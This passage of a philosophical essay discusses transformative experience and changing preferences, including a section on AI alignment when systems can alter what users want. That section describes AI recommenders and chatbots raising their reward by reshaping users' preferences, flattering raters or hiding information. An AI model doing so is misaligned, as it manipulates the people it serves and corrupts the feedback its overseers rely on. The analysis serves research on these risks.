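Paul's other objection in 2022 is that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future self as a third party. It combines the preferences of her selves much as a society might combine those of its citizens. But a woman thinking about parenthood wants to know what to do with her own life, and Paul thinks that detachment from one's future self is the problem that transformative experience creates.

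Pettigrew could reply that he means the comparison with society seriously. He writes that denying that a person is a single unified self is not especially new, and mentions Hume and some interpretations of Buddhism. But the comparison fits poorly in one respect, because other citizens exist however a voter votes, while the self who would value parenthood at 90 will exist only if the woman has a child. If she remains childless, there is no such self whose wishes she has ignored. A duty to consider the selves her decision affects therefore doesn't clearly explain why she should consider this one.

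The philosopher R. A. Briggs offers an alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Briggs gives priority to the preferences a person actually has during her life over those she would have had in other circumstances, but doesn't prioritize her present preferences over her future ones. This avoids favoring the woman's reluctance just because she feels it now. It is harder to see how it would guide her before she chooses. The parent's preferences will be among her actual ones only if she has the child, so she would have to know what she was going to do to know which preferences had priority.

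### Being glad afterwards

When their present and future preferences conflict, people often ask whether they will be glad they did something. Someone deciding between a run and a film may reason that she should go for the run because she would be glad she did. In 2009, Elizabeth Harman examined why this reasoning seems sound in some cases and bad in others.

Pettigrew discusses a case related to Harman's. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, who will not face this risk. If she doesn't wait, she will be glad she didn't, because she will love that particular child and would not exchange it for another. She can truthfully say this now, but it would be a bad reason not to wait.

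According to Pettigrew, the reasoning ignores what Deborah wants now. Suppose she now assigns a value of 30 to having the child with the illness and 80 to having the child without it, and would later assign 90 to having whichever child she had. If her later self gets weight *w* and her present self gets 1 − *w*, becoming pregnant now scores 30 + 60*w* and waiting scores 80 + 10*w*. Waiting is better for any *w* below 1, because she would be equally glad later either way and now prefers to have the child without the illness.

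He also thinks the reasoning makes the wrong comparison. It relies on how the later self would compare the life she has with the life she turned down, but the self who would have lived that other life might have judged it quite differently. A choice between two set menus illustrates the problem. The first is a pill that makes the diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, followed by lemon sorbet. The second is a pill that makes the diner hate both, but hate lemon sorbet slightly more, followed by chocolate ice cream. Someone who chooses the first will love the sorbet but wish it were chocolate. Someone who chooses the second will be glad the dessert isn't lemon but will hate eating it. The first menu is better, even though only the second leaves the diner glad about the choice of dessert.

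Regret can mislead in the same way. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, could write the novel she has been planning for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that the novel would disappoint her. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and regret not having written a book that would have met them.

Later gladness can still be evidence that an experience is good, as the visitors' approval of the Mystery Closet was. It is weaker evidence the more likely people are to be glad even when the experience is bad for them. Suppose someone initially thinks an experience is as likely to be good for her as bad. If 95 percent of people approve of a good experience and only 10 percent approve of a bad one, learning that she will approve raises the probability that it is good to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.90. If the experience makes 90 percent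 of people approve even when it is bad for them, the probability rises only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.51. The vampires' enthusiasm may be evidence of this weaker kind.

The same difficulty affects public policy. A nudge changes how choices are presented in order to steer people without forbidding anything. One test of its legitimacy is whether the people it steers approve. As Pettigrew explains, Paul and Sunstein objected in 2019 that this test often seems to fail when a nudge leads to a personally transformative experience. People may approve afterwards only because the nudge has changed their values.

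### Liking what one is stuck with

Philosophers use the term *adaptive preferences* for preferences that people form in response to having few options. For example, a girl whose family won't let her go to school may come to prefer staying at home, and as an adult may sincerely say she wouldn't have wanted anything else. Her contentment is weak evidence that staying at home was good for her, since she would probably have adapted to it even if it was bad for her.

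Adaptation isn't always a bad sign. A dancer who becomes a teacher after an injury may come to love teaching, and nobody would think she'd be better off still wishing for a career she couldn't have. People also adapt to lives they have chosen freely. Pettigrew cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi and colleagues which suggests that training as a police officer changes people's values to fit the job, beyond any change they would have gone through anyway. If adaptation were enough to discredit a preference, it would discredit many people's satisfaction with their work, and perhaps most parents' satisfaction with having children.

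In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) draws on transformative experience to argue that the same adaptive preference can be both good and bad for the person who has it. It can be objectionable from the perspective of one time in her life but not from that of another. The woman who stayed at home might therefore be right that her preference suits her life, even though her younger self would be right to object to acquiring it.

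This explains why people disagree so persistently about such cases, but it doesn't settle which perspective should guide a choice that is still open. If the family is deciding today whether to send the girl to school, her probable contentment at home shouldn't count for much, because she wants to go and would probably be content with her schooling too. As in Deborah's case, later approval that would follow either choice can't justify overriding what she wants now.

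### Choosing from present commitments

A person could avoid weighing her present preferences against her future ones by acting on the commitments she already has. *Choosing to be changed* describes Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering work in a hospital in war-torn Syria. The paper argues that if she values being a doctor and helping people in need, she has good reason to go, whatever the work would be like and however it might change her. Her reason comes from her practical identity, meaning the values, roles and relationships she endorses. That reason would still justify her decision if she came home caring about other things.

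To choose this way, Julia needs to know what she values, but not how the work will feel or what she will want afterwards. This approach helps less when a person's commitments conflict or don't bear on the choice. The prospective parent in the opening example may have no role or relationship that requires her to have a child or to refrain. Relying on present commitments also makes it hard to explain why someone might rationally want to change them.

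Pettigrew's example of Giang shows how that can happen. Giang values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to care slightly less about seriousness. His friend Gail seems to strike a better balance, and if he spends more time with her, his preferences will probably become more like hers. He doesn't yet value frivolity, so his present preferences don't support it directly. But he would welcome the change, unlike the young Russian, who dreaded his.

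The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the term *aspiration* for working towards a value one only partly grasps. A student might take a classical music class because she suspects there is something in the music that she can't yet hear. At first she may need a good grade or a strict teacher to keep her listening. If she is aspiring, though, she knows that her reasons are incomplete and hopes to replace them with the reasons of someone who loves music. Callard thinks she can be rational throughout, even though she can't yet say clearly what she is after.

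On this view, a transformation can happen gradually, not just at the moment of a single decision. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of love, neither having coffee with a new acquaintance nor the dinner that follows is transformative, but after several decades the couple may care about things they could not have imagined at the start. Someone can likewise approach parenthood gradually, by spending time with children and noticing what she comes to care about, and keep learning after her child is born.

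To aspire to a value, a person must already have some sense of it, regard that sense as inadequate and be able to improve it through practice. A woman who sees no value in parenthood can't aspire to value it, even if a forecast tells her that she would come to value it at 90. Aspiring to a value also doesn't guarantee that the value is good. A recruit who works hard to appreciate the teachings of a cult may go through the same stages as the music student.

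Ruth Chang considers choices that a person's existing reasons don't settle. She argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal either. If a law career and a teaching career were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, but often it doesn't. Chang thinks that a person can then commit herself to one of the options and thereby give herself a new reason to pursue it. On this account, a new parent's reasons may come partly from her commitment to being a parent, as well as from how having a child has changed her preferences.

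This kind of commitment requires the chooser to have weighed the reasons she already has and found that they don't settle the choice. If the prospective parent goes only by her present valuations of 20 and 60, her reasons do settle it, and she can't make having a child the better choice just by committing herself to it. But if she thinks that any weight between 0.5 and 0.65 on her later self would be reasonable, some of those weights favor parenthood and others favor childlessness. She could then perhaps regard the two lives as on a par and commit herself to one.

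She could do this because the forecast was complete. A woman deciding whether to become a vampire has no such forecast, so she can't easily tell whether all the reasons together leave the choice open or whether she is missing one that would settle it. Aspiration doesn't help her much either, because a single bite gives her no chance to practice.

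## What an AI should serve when it changes what people want

A woman deciding whether to have a child can ask beforehand how much the preferences she would have as a mother should count. The child may change what she wants but isn't responsible for learning what she wants and providing it. A video feed or personal assistant learns what a user wants in order to serve her, and what it shows her also affects what she wants next.

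In an AI-shaped life, where a person's activities, relationships and preferences form largely through interaction with AI systems, the person may never face a single transformative decision. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, mention how a weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan. The listener repeatedly chooses to play another song without ever deciding to become a fan. He already knows what playing another song is like, so no single choice is transformative in Paul's sense, but together the choices may change what he cares about.

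Pettigrew lets each person, including the prospective parent, choose within limits how much weight to give her present and future selves. Designers who train an AI system to satisfy its users make that choice for all of them, perhaps without noticing.

### A model in which preferences can change

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act according to people's preferences or values. Researchers often describe such a system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function represents the preferences of the person the system serves, and it normally stays fixed.

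In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose wants can change. The model includes her cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI system's actions can alter θ as well as the world. The system can therefore raise its score either by giving her more of what she wants or by changing what she wants. Before the scores can be added up, someone has to decide which θ should evaluate each step.

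Suppose a user values a day of hiking at 8 and a day on a feed at 3. One day on the feed permanently changes these values to 2 for hiking and 10 for the feed. Hiking doesn't change them. The designers want to know which activity the feed should encourage over the next five days.

| Values used for scoring | Five days of hiking | Five days on the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial values | 40 | 15 |
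| The values she holds on each day | 40 | 43 |
| The values each course leaves her with | 40 | 50 |
| The feed-shaped values, for both courses | 10 | 50 |

By her initial values, hiking is much better. If we score each day by the values she has when it begins, the feed scores 3 on the first day and 10 on each of the other four, and wins narrowly. It wins by more if we score all five days by the values she ends up with, and by far the most if we also score the hiking by her feed-shaped values. The facts are the same in every row, so the result depends on which of her values we use.

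The length of time also matters. If each day is scored by the values the user holds that day, hiking scores higher over three days, by 24 to 23, but the feed scores higher over four, by 33 to 32. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. In the example, even if the user hated her first day on the feed and scored it at −100, the feed would have the higher total after 56 days.

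Planning over a shorter period isn't a reliable remedy. It would protect the hiker, but a system that looks only one step ahead may show people clickbait, which gets their attention but later makes them trust its recommendations less. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

### Eight choices of evaluator

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each specifying whose scores count. The table applies them to the hiker, assuming she would hike and keep her initial values if the system did nothing.

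| Notion | What does the scoring | Result for the hiker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her values on each day | Feed | Rewards changing her if the change pays off later |
| Final reward | The values she ends up with | Feed | Ignores any objection she had at the start |
| Initial reward | The values she starts with | Hiking | Can lock in values she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The values she would have had without the system | Hiking | Gives up on helping her improve on those values |
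| Constrained real-time reward | Her values on each day, but the system may not alter how they develop | Hiking | May leave the system little it can do |
| Myopic reward | Her values now, with no regard for later steps | Hiking | Still allows influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
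| ParetoUD | Every set of values she could come to have | Hiking | May allow only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person might hold at any time. Among the permitted policies, it selects one that can't be improved by one set of values without becoming worse by another. Every day on the feed lowers the hiker's score by 5 points under her initial values, so the system must leave her alone.

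Five of the eight notions favor hiking, but the same numbers could describe a woman who finds piano practice dull at first and then comes to love it more than hiking. A system that followed any of those five notions would keep her from the piano. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own example, in which a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. With the same mathematics and a different story, the influence can seem desirable. Whether a change is good may therefore depend on facts that the scores leave out, such as how the change came about and what the person now cares about.

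Scoring everything by a person's initial values doesn't even guarantee that the system will leave them alone. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. A system that served his initial values would urge him to become a poet and then keep him writing poetry, although by then he would score each step at −10. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one and draw him back if he began to doubt.

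Companies already use methods that resemble some of these notions. Recommender systems based on reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, usually count a click as a reward at the moment it happens. This is close to real-time reward, although people may click on things they don't value. Chatbot developers often have people compare finished answers and train the system to produce the kind those people prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, because people judge the answer after it has affected them. A chatbot can then earn a better rating by flattering the judge or hiding information.

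Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no definitive answer about what is best for someone whose preferences change. They assume throughout that the designers know exactly what the person would want in every state, so better information wouldn't remove the difficulty. But people often help friends whose preferences are changing, in ways that everyone accepts, without a theory of which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues hope AI systems could find similarly acceptable compromises.

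Another limit of their model is that it scores what happens to a person but doesn't let her say directly which changes in her own preferences she would welcome. People use such wishes when they judge a change. The hiker might be happy to develop a taste for birdwatching but horrified at the thought of losing interest in the outdoors. Carroll and colleagues suggest that allowing for these wishes might help to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence.

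### Learning what one wants or coming to want something else

Sometimes it is easy to choose which preferences an assistant should serve, because the person has only found out what she wanted all along. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish this kind of learning from what they call genuine value change. If a user is still discovering her tastes or has false beliefs about her options, an assistant can aim at her idealized preferences. But people's preferences also drift, adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and change because people decide to change them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that the new preferences in such cases are no better informed or more rational than the old ones, so an assistant can't choose between them on those grounds.

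The hiker's scores could fit either description. Her 3 for the feed may have been a bad guess, and on the first day she discovered that she had always been someone who would enjoy it. The fall in her score for hiking, from 8 to 2, looks more like the feed's effect on her than a discovery, because it is hard to see what a day indoors taught her about hiking.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Paul's work twice, once on people who change their values by adopting a new way of life, and once on the difficulty of weighing past, present and future selves. Paul's examples make their distinction harder to apply. On her account, a new parent's preferences change because of what she has learned, so she is better informed and also has different values. An assistant that tried to serve a childless woman's informed preferences might therefore end up serving the preferences she would have as a mother.

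Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow an ideal of good assistance instead of maximizing the satisfaction of anyone's preferences. They suggest that a good assistant admits it is unsure what a person wants and, when she faces a hard choice, helps her make an informed one without deciding which option is best. It also lets her values develop through reflection, exploration or even drift, but doesn't manipulate them.

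Carroll and colleagues' example of Alice shows the limits of this ideal. Alice is worried about her health, so she asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Weeks later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant had spent those weeks soothing her worries because this made her easier to satisfy, it would have manipulated her, and the ideal condemns that whether we side with the earlier Alice or the later one. If she changed her mind without this encouragement, a good assistant might remind her of her earlier request and ask whether she is sure. It isn't clear what the ideal requires if she insists.

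The proposal therefore replaces the question of which self to serve with that of which kinds of influence are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide this collectively. It may well be easier to settle, since people who disagree about which of Alice's selves her assistant should serve can agree that it shouldn't deceive her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider how to remove a system's incentive to change the instructions its user gives it. A system that gets more reward for easy requests has a reason to persuade its user to make them. They describe a system that would rank two outcomes only if the user's instructions were the same in both, and would treat all other pairs as incomparable. It would try to do well at whatever she asked, with no steady tendency to push her toward other requests. It is unclear how to build such a system at scale, and it could still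 change what she wanted by accident.

### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, and that designers should therefore control how they do it. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. A system would try to improve a person's well-being within five constraints:

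- It should not create lasting conflict between the layers of her preferences.
- She should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
- The system should change her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with how they would otherwise have developed.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

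Requiring the hiker to endorse the outcome would not protect her, because that requirement relies on the preferences she has at the end, when she scores five days on the feed at 50 and five days of hiking at 10. The limit on influence is more useful here. Her two scores moved by 6 and 7 points in one day, which a daily limit of 2 points for each would prevent. The feed could still produce the same change in four days, so Kanwal and Tran also limit the total change.

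Someone has to set these limits and choose what to compare the system with. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor, who may be expected to change a pupil a good deal. This is a sensible way to treat the feed and the piano differently, but it works because the designers have already decided that piano lessons are a good influence. When they set the limits and the comparison, they are also choosing the evaluator. Kanwal and Tran accept that alignment remains underdetermined until people decide which changes count as improvements, and they want designers to make those decisions openly.

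A system can also influence people by keeping them as they are. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates 1,000 users, each with a personal assistant. Each user's values are a point in a space with many dimensions, and so is her "environmental optimum", the values that would serve her best in current conditions. As conditions change, the optimum moves and she gradually follows it. Her assistant's estimate of her values is always slightly out of date, so the assistant pulls her back toward her earlier values.

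For a single user, they calculate how far behind the moving optimum she will eventually settle:

lag = *v* × (*α* + *λ*) / (*λ* × *w*)

Here *v* is the speed of the optimum, *α* the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* the rate at which it updates its picture of her, and *w* the rate at which she learns from her surroundings. With the paper's default settings (*v* = 0.002, *α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the lag is 0.08. Without the assistant's pull it would be 0.04, so the pull doubles it. If the assistant updated its picture five times as fast, the lag would fall to 0.048.

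Tomašev and colleagues connect this result with Paul's work, arguing that an assistant that anchors people to their present values may keep them from having the experiences that would have changed them. They recommend that when a user is mismatched with her surroundings, an assistant should anchor her less strongly and update its model of her faster.

To do this, the assistant would have to know which values suit the surroundings. The simulation assumes what those values are and scores people by how well they fit, so fit with the environment becomes the standard for evaluating people. Somebody who learned to approve of an oppressive society would get a high score, which is the usual worry about adaptive preferences. Tomašev and colleagues say that they are not making ethical claims and that resisting society can be a moral necessity. The simulation also assumes that assistants pull people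 toward their past values, so it shows what would follow if they did but can't establish whether real ones do.

### How much people's judgments vary anyway

To find out whether an AI system has changed someone's values, a researcher needs to know how much that person's answers would have varied without it. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this for one kind of moral judgment. They asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including how many children depended on the patients, how many years of life they would gain, and how much they used to drink.

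Participants could complete up to five sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 of these choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order each time. The results come from the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

When these participants faced the same choice repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the choice. They varied more when each patient had several advantages over the other. If someone departs from her usual answer at random 10 percent of the time, two of her answers to the same question will differ 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A study that questioned her once before and once after she used an AI system could easily mistake this random variation for the system's influence.

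Keswani and colleagues also trained simple AI models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was, on average, 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent reasoning were both relatively unstable than for people who were stable in both respects. For the unstable group, predictions generally got worse as more time passed since the training data was collected.

Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. If they had grown tired, an AI system should probably follow their earlier answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues note that a record of choices can't show which happened, because it leaves out people's reasons. Their participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions over a few days, so the figures may not apply to doctors or to changes over several years.

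### Evidence that AI systems change what people want

The best evidence of AI influence is on how brief contact changes people's opinions and beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues cite three studies. Jakesch and colleagues found in a 2023 randomized experiment that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on a policy issue. In a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4 percent of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person it was addressing.

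These results make it plausible that AI systems could change people's values, but none of the three studies followed people through months of ordinary use. Costello and colleagues measured a lasting change in belief rather than values. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory may want different things as a result, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would count much of that as learning. The avatar experiment came closer to measuring preferences, but it measured them after just one conversation.

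Studies of social media cover longer use, but the effects they find are harder to attribute to AI. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In another study, researchers randomly assigned people to leave Facebook before the 2018 American elections. Those who left became less politically polarized, read less news and reported greater well-being. The second study is better evidence that a platform affects its users' attitudes over time. But leaving Facebook also means losing contact with friends and gaining free time, so the study can't isolate the effect of the software that selects posts.

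The evidence is therefore fairly strong that AI systems can change what people believe, but much weaker that long use changes what they value. A more informative study would randomly assign people to use an assistant or go without one for a year. Researchers would ask both groups the same questions several times before, during and after the year, so that they could allow for the ordinary variation that Keswani and colleagues found. They would also ask people the reasons for any change, which would help distinguish learning from a change in values. For example, a woman might give up hiking because her assistant told her it was damaging her knees, or because hills now bore her.

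## Whether one fully informed advisor could compare many different lives

The hiker valued hiking more than the feed until a day on the feed changed her tastes, so her earlier and later selves disagree about how she should spend her time. A judge who knew exactly what both activities were like, and what each would do to her, might be able to settle the disagreement. On a full-information account, the right judge is the hiker herself, with far more knowledge than she actually has. This ideal advisor would consider every life the actual hiker could lead and tell her what to want.

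Philosophers have described this advisor as having greater and greater powers of imagination, so that she can know what each life would be like. Critics doubt that one person could have all this knowledge and still choose.

### From foresight to vivid imagination

In 1874 the moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the consequences of everything he could do. Imagination is needed as well as foresight because a man may correctly foresee that he will spend the winter alone in a lighthouse and still have no real sense of what months of solitude are like.

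*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on whether criticisms of these theories also apply to Yudkowsky's proposal, quotes two later versions of Sidgwick's idea. In 1971 John Rawls had the person review what it would be like to carry out each of her plans. In 1982 the economist John Harsanyi asked that she have all the relevant factual information, reason with great care and be in a suitable state of mind. Whether Harsanyi asks for less than Rawls depends on whether knowing what an experience is like counts as having factual information. Jackson and Lewis disagreed about this in the case of Mary.

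In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed a theory of morality, not of one person's good, on which an act is right if any "ideal observer" would approve of it. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) explains that this observer knows every nonmoral fact, has unlimited powers of imagination, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. Because Firth stipulates that the observer can imagine anything, he doesn't need to explain how it could imagine being a vampire. It is less obvious that someone who can imagine every possible experience would be normal in other respects.

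Richard Brandt (1979) described a procedure that is closer to something real people could try. A person repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible, and the desires that survive are her rational ones. A smoker might keep picturing what cigarettes do to his lungs until he no longer wanted one. This works when the person has what she needs to imagine the information vividly. But a human who repeatedly tells herself that vampires enjoy blood still doesn't know what they enjoy about it.

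Peter Railton gives the standard model of an ideal advisor. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines an improved version, A+, who reasons without error and has "complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his environment." What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual circumstances. Railton doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself, because A+ and A have different needs. Someone who wants to see a film has a reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know, so she wouldn't want to look it up.

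### Lewis on value and on experience

Imagination is also central to Lewis's theory of value. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value, meaning to want to want, under ideal conditions. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. If a woman has heard monks praise a life of silence but has never seriously imagined living one, her lack of interest is weak evidence about whether such a life is valuable.

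This fits awkwardly with *What Experience Teaches*, which he had published a year earlier. If people generally can't imagine a new kind of experience until they have had it, it is unclear what the fullest possible acquaintance with a vampire's life would be for a human. It might mean the fullest she can manage as a human, but then she would be judging a life she can hardly imagine. It might instead mean the acquaintance she would have after becoming a vampire, but then a vampire would be doing the valuing.

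Lewis doesn't contradict himself, because his theory is about what makes something a value, and it could be true even if nobody could find out what some values are. He also allows that counterfeit traces of an experience might acquaint a person with a life she had never lived. But a disposition is something a person already has, as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. If becoming acquainted with a life changes what she is disposed to value, her reaction afterwards may reveal only her new disposition. The same problem affects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's later use of Lewis's theory to assess posthuman lives.

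### An advisor who has only reports

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. According to *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he relies on the claims that a person can't evaluate some lives without experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. Sobel then looks for a way to give an advisor the knowledge she needs.

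Suppose that Nadia, who is twenty, could join a silent religious order or become a war reporter. Her advisor might read a report on each life that covers every prayer, deadline and friendship. But if only the person living a life can know some of its features, even a perfect report could omit what would make Nadia love or hate the convent. The vampires' reports in *Becoming a Vampire* are incomplete in the same way.

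Dougherty and colleagues would answer that a report only needs to include how much Nadia would value each life, as visitors to the Mystery Closet told Mary how much they had valued it. But a nun's enthusiasm for the convent might come from preferences that Nadia doesn't yet have, as might the vampires' enthusiasm for their new life.

A person's judgment of a life can also depend on whether she is living it. In *Phenomenal Well-Being*, Campbell (2006) imagines Jackie, a happily married woman whose husband has been having a secret affair with her sister for years. Jackie sees a film about a woman in the same position and judges that woman's life very pitiable. That afternoon she discovers the affair. She may now decide that her own life isn't pitiable, because it also contains friendships, pleasures and projects that she used to undervalue. She may have judged the woman in the film too hastily,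 or she may now be protecting herself from the truth. Campbell says it is difficult to tell which judgment shows how her life is going for her.

In the cinema, Jackie was much like an advisor with a report. She knew the relevant facts about the marriage in the film, but she gave little thought to what else the woman's life might contain. A fuller report could have corrected that mistake, but it would have helped less if Jackie's second judgment came from a change in what mattered to her.

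### An advisor who lives the lives one after another

If reports aren't enough, the advisor could live as a nun and then as a reporter. But years of silence might make a newsroom unbearable, and years of danger and deadlines might make a convent feel empty. Suppose she scores each life out of 100, and would score either one much lower if she had already lived the other.

| Order | Score for the convent | Score for reporting | Better life |
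|---|---|---|---|
| Convent first | 80 | 30 | Convent |
| Reporting first | 40 | 70 | Reporting |

In both orders, she favors the life she lives first, so her verdict depends on an arbitrary choice of where to begin. Ten lives could be lived in 3,628,800 different orders (10 × 9 × ... × 1).

A defender could average the scores over both orders, which gives 60 for the convent and 50 for reporting. This removes the arbitrariness, but half of each average comes from someone who has already lived the other life, and Nadia will never be in that position. If she enters the convent, she will do so as a young woman who has never been to a war, so the score that bears on her choice is 80.

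Sometimes a person's inexperience is part of her life. A farmer in an isolated valley may be content partly because she has never thought of living anywhere else. An advisor who had already lived in several cities could work the same fields and eat the same meals, but she wouldn't experience them as the farmer does. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as saying that the limitations that idealization removes play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value things as we do. Removing them may therefore prevent the advisor from learning what life is like for the people who have them.

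### An advisor who forgets

Sobel considers a third method the most plausible. The advisor lives each life but loses her memory of it before beginning the next. After the last life, all her memories return and she compares the lives. In Nadia's case this avoids the problem of order, since the advisor experiences the convent at 80 and reporting at 70.

The difficulty comes when her memories return. As a nun she had no memory of the wars, but now she remembers them along with the silence of the convent. The convent may seem narrow to her in a way it never did at the time, and she may no longer be able to judge it as the nun would. Although she remembers everything she experienced, she looks back on it from a point of view she had in neither life.

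She could get around this by writing down a score at the end of each life, before she forgets it. Somebody would then have to combine the scores, which raises Villiger's problem of matching two people's scales again. If each point on the reporter's scale were worth 1.2 points on the nun's, the reporter's 70 would become 84 and reporting would score higher. Neither the nun nor the reporter can check this conversion rate, because neither remembers the other's life.

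What a person values changes with age, so the ideal advisor for Nadia at twenty may reach a different verdict from the ideal advisor for Nadia at fifty. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* calls this the "too many voices" objection. Choosing one age would be arbitrary, and a defender of the theory who expects the advisors to agree has to explain why they would.

Sobel also suggests that recovering the memories of so many lives might drive the advisor insane. Defining the ideal advisor as sane doesn't answer this objection if anyone enough like Nadia to speak for her would go mad, because then no suitable advisor would exist. Still, the objection is weaker than the others because it depends on a guess about how a mind would respond to something that has never happened.

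### When the advisor looks down on ordinary life

In Sobel's last objection, the advisor is so used to her own perfection that she thinks Nadia, her actual self, would be better off dead. She might regard ordinary human life as many people would regard their own lives after severe brain damage. Her judgment would then reflect how far Nadia's life falls short of hers rather than how good Nadia's life is.

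Yudkowsky, in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, compares this to a bias that psychologists have found in ordinary choices. People tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position, and they typically weigh losses 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as equal gains. Suppose the advisor's own life is worth 100, Nadia's is worth 60 and death is worth 0. If the advisor counts losses double, she counts the drop from 100 to 60 as −80, and she may conclude that Nadia would be better off at 0. But death is a drop of 100, which she should count as −200 by the same measure. She favors death only because she judges Nadia's life from her own position and doesn't judge death that way. Yudkowsky argues that idealizing someone's preferences would involve removing such inconsistencies. Railton's requirement that A+ consider what he would want if he were in A's position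 also helps.

He also questions Sobel's assumption that living a life puts someone in the best position to judge it. If he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want the strength of an addict's craving to count as a reason to give him heroin. He would prefer an advisor who judges the experiences he might have by his present values, including his concern for his future selves.

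The example is persuasive because most people already know enough about heroin to distrust an addict's recommendation. It is harder to say whether Nadia should distrust the nun she might become. If the advisor keeps Nadia's present values, she avoids the corrupting effects of any life she considers, but she may also fail to appreciate what is good about the convent. She would be in much the same position as the advisor who had only reports.

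### Whether anyone could appreciate every life

Sobel's advisor has trouble comparing lives because of what she has already experienced. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a problem that would remain even if she remembered none of it. People often imagine that they could choose well from a "birds-eye point of view" that took in everything they would experience and think in each of their possible lives. Rosati doubts that any one person could have such a view, because what someone takes in about a life depends on her character and concerns.

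Norlin (1995), who reviewed the article, explains this by contrasting a choice between ice cream flavors with a choice between lives. Choosing between licorice and peach is easy for anyone who has tried both, because a person's tastes will be the same whichever flavor she eats. Now suppose she is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. She needs sensitivity to others' feelings to appreciate the first, but that sensitivity would keep her from appreciating the second. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to change her character to suit each life. It is hard to see what settled personality she would have left as a basis for preferring one life to the other.

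Wiping the advisor's memory doesn't help, because she could forget the sympathetic life completely and still be too considerate to enjoy the obtuse one. She would need a different temperament to enjoy it, and whoever compared the two lives afterwards would also have a particular temperament.

Rosati shows that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to serious problems, but Norlin points out that this doesn't prove the advisor is impossible. People can partly appreciate characters unlike their own. A novelist, for example, can write convincingly about a callous man while being horrified by him. That understanding may be enough to reject a callous life, but it falls well short of the complete appreciation that a full-information account requires. It may be weakest for lives that depend on desires the novelist has never had, which Arpaly thinks are among the hardest things to imagine.

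### Why the actual person should listen

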